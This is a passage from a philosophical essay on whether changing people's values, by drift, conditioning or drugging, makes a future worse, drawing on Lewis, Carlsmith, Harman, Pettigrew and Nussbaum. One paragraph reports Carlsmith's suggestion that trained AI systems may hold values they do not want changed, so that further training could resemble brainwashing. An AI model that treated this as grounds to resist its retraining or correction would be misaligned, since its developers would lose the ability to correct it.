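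Disagreement doesn't refute realism either. Historians might never agree about what Julius Caesar ate on the morning of his death, because no record survives, but there is still a correct answer. A realist can say that there is also a correct answer about the value of paperclips, even if a paperclip-maker never accepts it. The maker may lack some ability that it needs, or want paperclips too much to think clearly. Lasting disagreement among careful thinkers does make it harder for a realist to say why she trusts her own judgement, since the maker can explain *her* dissent in the same way, but that is a problem about what she can know. Disagreement would be a more serious problem for Smith's view, which requires convergence.

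Even if moral realism is true and everybody discovered the moral facts, people might not act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct morality to seem weird, or even alien, to most of us. They imagine a man buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after countless years of reflection he would no longer think his partner's interests more important than a stranger's, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

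People who still want different things after this reflection could try to divide the future. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way, utilitarians get the other galaxies within reach, and both groups think the result is nearly as good as it could be. The hedonist and the art lover might make a similar deal about the contented world. A maker who wanted as many paperclips as possible would be harder to satisfy, because she would count every galaxy that went to someone else as a loss. She would have a reason to bargain if the others had something she needed or could defend what they had, but if she held all the power and cared nothing for their wishes, she could take everything.

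## Whether it matters how the values were changed

People who can't agree about paperclips may argue, bargain or divide the galaxies between them. A side with enough power could also end the disagreement by changing the other side's values. Something like this may have happened to our descendants in the reshaped world, and many people will object to the change before they consider the result. That objection might be another reason to call the reshaped world bad, or it might be about something other than the world itself.

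### C. S. Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer (not the David Lewis who defended the dispositional theory of value), discussed such a change in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that "man's conquest of nature" always means that some people gain power over others, using nature as their instrument. An air passenger, for example, cannot fly by himself, and those who control the aeroplane can refuse to carry him. The same applies across time, because each generation shapes the next. If one generation ever gained complete control over what its descendants valued, every later generation would live under its power. However good the descendants' machines were, their ancestors would already have decided what those machines were used for. Within the dominant generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the decisions.

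Teachers have always tried to influence what children value, but Lewis thought they had been limited because their methods didn't work very well and because they considered themselves bound by the standard they taught. He called that standard the *Tao*, a Chinese word he borrowed for the basic morality he believed all civilisations shared. A Roman father who believes it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and tells his son so, is passing on a standard that applies to him too. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for young men to die for their country, he is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, raising him for a purpose the son knows nothing about.

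Conditioners who reject the Tao have no such standard. They may feel a duty to posterity, but they must also decide whether later people should feel any duties, and Lewis thought they could not appeal to duty to decide that. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they must also decide whether anyone will go on caring about it. Once they have explained away every motive that depends on being justified, they are left with those that don't, such as appetite and curiosity. These come from heredity, digestion and the weather. So the Conditioners impose on everyone who comes after them whatever nature happens to make them want. Lewis concluded that only a law above both rulers and ruled can prevent rule from being tyranny.

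Lewis allowed that the common morality can develop. A poet who loves his language may change it a great deal, but not as an outsider would who wanted simpler spelling for business purposes. A legitimate moral reformer shows that one accepted rule conflicts with another that its defenders think more fundamental. Lewis can therefore distinguish between different histories of the reshaped world. It might be development if people's love of beauty led them by stages to admire well-made wire, but not if somebody engineered the admiration because he owned the wire.

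### Creating Bob and rewriting Alice

Lewis's argument doesn't show that an objective standard exists. Even if tyranny follows from the lack of one, there may be no standard, and we may be tyrants. Carlsmith makes this point in *On the abolition of man* and adds that falsely believing in such a standard would make matters worse, because rulers who wrongly think they have authority are less likely to notice that they are oppressing anyone.

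Carlsmith also denies that tyranny follows. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible. You can divert it towards another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to exist. If you do, you decide which values the world will contain, but you don't break into Alice's house and alter her brain. Alice never exists, so she doesn't lose anything she cared about. Carlsmith follows Parfit in thinking that nearly all our influence on future generations is of this kind, because what we do now affects which people will be born.

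Changing an existing person is different from creating a different person, but that difference doesn't cover everything that worried Lewis. He was writing about education and propaganda as well as breeding, and a child who starts school already exists, so her teachers will change her. The distinction is also hard to build an ethics on, as Carlsmith admits, because it treats changing Alice into Bob as very different from never creating Alice.

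Lewis's next objection is that the more an earlier generation has settled people's values, the less free those people are. But suppose Bob's creator knows that Bob will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and that he will choose joy. Bob can still think about it for as long as he likes, and nobody threatens him. He chooses joy because he loves it. Everyone's values have causes, and it is hard to see why it should matter to Bob's freedom whether those causes include another person's plans. If you learned that some powerful being had created you because you would end up in your present job, you would still be as able to resign as you were before. This view is a form of *compatibilism*, which holds that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it.

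If compatibilism is true, the people of the reshaped world can be as free as we are, but those who shaped them may still have done something wrong. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy may act freely, but most of us would still object to the dictator.

Lewis's claim that duty can't be both judge and defendant also seems mistaken. Even if we could make everyone call tails legs from tomorrow, a dog would still have four legs today. Similarly, people who could make their descendants love cruelty can still judge by their present values that they shouldn't, because it would lead to more cruelty.

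People who reject realism can therefore oppose conditioning. Carlsmith, whose best guess is that realism is false, is generally happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of them doing it by adjusting his neurons. He thinks it matters whether people consent, understand what they are consenting to and are free to leave. Realists need such rules too, because even if there is a true morality, it may well forbid us to pin people down and rewire them until they accept it.

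It may sometimes be right to change someone's values without their consent. Suppose a Nazi is about to shoot five children, and you can stop him only by firing a dart with a drug that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith would fire it. Firing the dart is justified because the man is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from ours, so we couldn't justify using it on a peaceful neighbour who collects paperclips.

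His essay is mainly about artificial minds, whose makers sometimes say they are creating Bob, not rewriting Alice. He doubts this describes current methods. Developers adjust a system repeatedly, and at some point it may have values it doesn't want them to change. If such a system matters morally, further training could resemble brainwashing.

### Telling argument from propaganda

Carlsmith concedes that people who reject realism have no obvious way to distinguish moral argument from propaganda. A realist can say that argument helps people see the truth. An anti-realist can say something similar when she helps a paperclip-maker work out what follows from the maker's own values, such as the need for better wire. But suppose the anti-realist wants the maker to value happiness, and nothing in the maker's values supports it. If there is no truth for them to discover, her eloquence seems merely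 to cause the maker's mind to become more like hers, as a drug might.

She could decide to influence people only in ways they would endorse by their own standards. But young children don't have settled standards. When parents want to teach their daughter to share, there may be no fact about whether her own standards favor sharing. If they teach her nothing, other people and chance events will shape her instead. Adults' standards aren't fully settled either. Friendship, art and love change what they care about, often in ways they could not have approved beforehand.

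But we can describe much of the difference between argument and propaganda without mentioning moral truth. Someone who argues honestly offers reasons that she finds convincing too, lets her listener examine them, and is prepared to change her own mind. A propagandist usually does better if his audience doesn't know what he is doing. By this test, Lewis's father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country may be arguing if he believes it, but not if he doesn't, whether or not the claim is true. The test only sorts methods of persuasion, though. An anti-realist who prefers honest argument is relying on her own respect for other people, and she can't show that a paperclip-maker who uses whatever method works has missed a fact.

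### What later approval proves

The people who reshaped the world might defend themselves by saying that everyone is now glad of the change. Governments can use a similar defence. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend that governments "nudge" people towards better choices, judge whether a nudge is legitimate by whether the people nudged think things turned out well. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a problem with this test in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022). If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values have changed.

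Later approval sometimes shows that a choice was right, but not always. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and inferred that she should work. That seems like good reasoning. Now suppose a fourteen-year-old is wondering whether to have a baby. She knows that if she has one, she will love him and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks the girl would be wrong to infer that she should conceive now, even though her later gladness would be reasonable and would not rest on false information.

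Harman thinks that only waiting is reasonable. So it doesn't explain the girl's mistake to say that she would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, since that would suggest that she can't go wrong. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad wouldn't help either. A mother of four who is barely coping may know that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child anyway, her love for it will make her more glad than she would have been about a prudent decision not to have it.

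Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Roughly, the principle is that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, you should have that preference already. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. In forming beliefs you always aim at the truth, so you should treat your better-informed future self as an expert. But what you can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. Because the mother loves her son, she can reasonably prefer her life with him to a life without him that would have been better in most ways. The girl doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason.

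Harman says the same about parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, and he and his parents will reasonably be glad that he is who he is. She thinks they should still choose the implant, because she thinks it is considerably worse to be deaf. That view is controversial, and some deaf adults find it insulting. But her objection to the principle requires only that the later gladness doesn't oblige the parents to refuse the implant.

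The people of the reshaped world may be glad in the same way. They love their friends and their work, and they can't identify with the music lovers they might have been. We would expect them to feel this whether or not the change was a good idea, so their gladness does little to support the engineers' defence, though it doesn't count against the engineers either. To show that the change was a mistake, someone using Harman's approach would have to add that the other future would have been better in the ways we should care about, which is what we are trying to find out.

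Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning makes the wrong comparison. Suppose the altered people would rate their paperclip world at 8 out of 10 and a world of concerts at 1, while unaltered people would rate the world of concerts at 8. The reasoning compares the altered people's 8 with their own 1, which makes the change look like a huge success. Pettigrew would compare their 8 with the unaltered people's 8, because he thinks the altered people's opinion of a world they will never live in is irrelevant. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, similarly holds that how you would have felt about a life you never led has no bearing on what is prudent.

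### Adaptive preferences

Approval also seems suspect when people have got used to having very little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that some grapes are sour only because he can't reach them. A government that cared only about how satisfied its citizens were would see no reason to help people who had stopped wanting what they couldn't have. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem about poor women in India who had never thought of their low pay or poor health as an injustice. She argued that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and proposed a list of central capabilities that includes health, play and some control over one's surroundings.

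Elster objects mainly to how a preference arose, and Nussbaum mainly to what people lack, so a preference can be open to one objection and not the other. A man of forty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer may have adapted just as the fox did, and he is probably better off. A woman who gives up all her friendships after long and free reflection may still have lost something important.

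The paperclip worlds don't fit the fable very well. In the contented world, nobody settled for paperclips after failing to get music. In the reshaped world, some people may have done so at first, if the concert halls closed before tastes changed. We could test this by reopening the halls, but once tastes had changed thoroughly, everyone would stay away. To object even then, a critic would need a claim like Nussbaum's about what people should be able to have.

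We also risk dismissing people just because their contentment surprises us. Harman mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticises the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are like the fox. Harman agrees that we can't infer from their gladness that being deaf is as good as hearing, but she doesn't think the gladness is misguided.

### Ten generations

Values can also change slowly, with everyone's approval. Suppose each of ten generations has 100 points of priority to divide between paperclips and everything else, and runs its world accordingly. The first generation gives paperclips 0 points, the second gives them 10, and so on up to the tenth, which gives them 90. Every generation accepts a difference of 10 points from its own values, is uneasy about 20, and rejects 30 or more.

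| Generation | Points for paperclips | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 to 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 and 5 | 1, and 7 to 10 |
| 7 | 60 | 6 and 8 | 1 to 4, and 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 1 to 7 |

Every generation accepts its children's values, but the first generation rejects the values of seven of the nine that follow it. These judgments are consistent, because changes small enough for each generation to accept can add up to one that the first would reject.

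If the first generation could foresee all this, it might refuse even the first step, as a person might refuse a first cigarette. Or it could accept the first step but forbid its descendants ever to move more than 20 points from its own values. The third generation, already at 20, then could not raise children with values it would be happy for them to have, because people long dead had forbidden it. The first generation would be doing what Lewis feared the Conditioners would do, but to protect the old values. Without a limit, nobody forces values on anyone, but the tenth generation still ends up with values that would have horrified the first.

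For a realist, the values get worse at every step if paperclips really deserve no points, and better if they deserve 90. On the fixed reading of subjectivism, the first and tenth generations both speak truly when they call each other's worlds bad, and the fourth can truly call both of those worlds bad. On the flexible reading, all ten worlds are good, because each generation approves of its own world.

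A constructivist will judge the drift from each generation's standpoint. The first seven generations all reject the values their great-grandchildren will have, so each has a reason to stop the drift before those great-grandchildren are born. No two of these generations would stop it at the same point. Korsgaard would also ask whether the children in each generation grew up able to question what their parents taught them.

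An expressivist in the first generation can condemn the tenth generation's world and say that its people are wrong to approve of it. For her, whether nine free acceptances in a row make the result all right is a further moral question. Ann endorsed each small change in herself, which suggested that her original judgement against paperclips was unstable. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to generations, because nobody in the first generation becomes part of the tenth. Even if your great-grandchildren would change their minds, that doesn't show that you would change yours. An error theorist will say that no generation is right, though she can still report which changes each generation would have wanted to prevent.

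### Weighing earlier and later values together

Instead of picking one set of values as the standard, we could combine several. Pettigrew proposes this for a single life. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. He suggests that we think of a person as a kind of corporation, made up of selves at different times, with the present self as its chief executive. When she makes a decision, the present self should rely on her own beliefs about what is likely to happen. But she should rate each possible outcome by a weighted average of the ratings that her past, present and future selves would give it. The value of an option *a* is then

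V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*, given *a*) × Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(*a*, *s*)

Here P is her current probability for situation *s* if she chooses *a*, Uᵢ is the rating her self at time *i* gives the outcome in that situation, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

The weights depend on how closely the selves are connected. Pettigrew adapts this idea from Parfit, who had been asking what follows morally from different views of personal identity since *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A past or future self may get more weight if it shares many of the present self's memories, beliefs or values, or if one has benefited from the other's sacrifices.

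In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. By her present values, conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But joining the police would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose that she gives conservation 6 out of 10 and police work 3. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 7. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same and her later self will still give it 6. (These numbers are invented.) She is certain of all this, ignores her past selves, and gives her present and later selves equal weight:

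- Police work: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 7) = 5
- Conservation: (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 6) = 6

So she should choose conservation. Police work would score higher only if her later self had more than three-quarters of the weight. At 0.8, for example, police work would score 6.2 and conservation 6.

Some subjectivists reject the averaging. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer describes one camp that treats only current desires as fundamental sources of reasons. On this view, Aneri's later love of conformity matters only if she cares about it now.

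We could try applying the same method to only the first and last of the ten generations. Suppose the first generation gives an unchanged future 8 and a drift to paperclips 1. The last generation will give the paperclip future 9 if values drift, but if they don't, it will share the first generation's values and give the unchanged future 8. The unchanged future therefore scores 8 however we weight the two generations, and the paperclip future scores higher only if the last generation gets more than seven-eighths of the weight.

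If every person counts equally and the last generation has ten times as many people as the first, the last generation gets ten-elevenths of the weight, and the paperclip future wins by about 8.3 to 8. But then a planner could justify almost any change by producing enough people who would like it, as the ruler with the dead river did. If the weights instead depend on shared values, the last generation gets hardly any weight, and the verdict is nearly the same as on the fixed reading.

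Pettigrew's proposal is about individuals, and much of its appeal is lost when the selves are separate people. If Aneri puts up with some frustration now, she will enjoy the result herself, but nothing the tenth generation enjoys can compensate the first for what it lost. Aneri can also claim to act for all her selves, while the first generation has no such standing to act for the tenth. Finally, Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every outcome contains the same number of selves, but choices about the distant future affect how many people there will be.

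The ratings also have to be on a common scale. He compares ignoring this to averaging the earth's temperature using Celsius readings from the north and Fahrenheit readings from the south. It is already hard to know whether a 7 from Aneri after ten years in the police would mean the same as a 7 from her now. It would be much harder to compare our enjoyment of a concert with the enjoyment that someone who has never cared for music gets from a well-bent wire.

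### Two futures with the same people in them

Suppose two futures are exactly alike from the year 3000 onwards. In both, people love paperclips, have the same friendships and tell the same jokes. In one, people came to love paperclips through centuries of free discussion. In the other, a committee made them love paperclips by secretly drugging the water in 2900, and then destroyed its records. If you had to choose which future to be born into in 3000, you would seem to have no reason to prefer either. This suggests that how people's values changed does not make a future worse.

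Carlsmith observes that consequentialists often set aside the origin of a harm, since a child with malaria is just as ill whether the disease arose naturally or because of an injustice. He adds that on richer ethical views, a harm's origin often does matter.

Even if life after 3000 is equally good in both futures, the committee wronged the people alive in 2900 by altering what they cared about without asking them. Similarly, if a man has two equally beautiful paintings, one bought and one stolen, the theft gives him a reason to return the stolen one but doesn't make it less beautiful.

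A wrongful change can also have a good result. If somebody had ended slavery by drugging the slaveholders' wine, he might have wronged the slaveholders, but the world without slavery would still have been better. Things can also get worse without such a wrong, since ten generations could drift into a life without friendship although none of them wronged the next. Someone who dislikes the reshaped world therefore has to decide whether she objects to how people's values were changed or to the world that resulted. If she objects only to the conditioning, she has no complaint against the contented world itself, or against descendants who came to love paperclips freely.

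It isn't obvious how anyone in the drugged future could put things right. A stolen painting can go back to its owner, but by 3000 nobody wants the old values back. Anyone who put an antidote in the water would be doing to the people of 3000 what the committee did to their ancestors. If a few families had escaped the drug and still loved music, the others might owe them help in keeping it alive.

How people's values were changed still affects how much their agreement counts as evidence. If a wire company paid for the drug, the popularity of paperclips gives us no reason to think they have any merit.

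Some people will deny that the two futures are equally good even after 3000. A man who discovers that his wife first loved him because of a potion may feel that he has lost something, although she is as fond of him as ever. If contentment is worth less when people acquired it in the wrong way, the contentment in the drugged future may be worth less too. But nobody drugged the people born after 2900. They learned to love paperclips from their parents, as children do in the other future. If a wrong done to their great-grandparents could spoil their contentment, similar wrongs would spoil much of ours, since most of us probably have ancestors who changed their religion or their loyalties because a conqueror forced them to.
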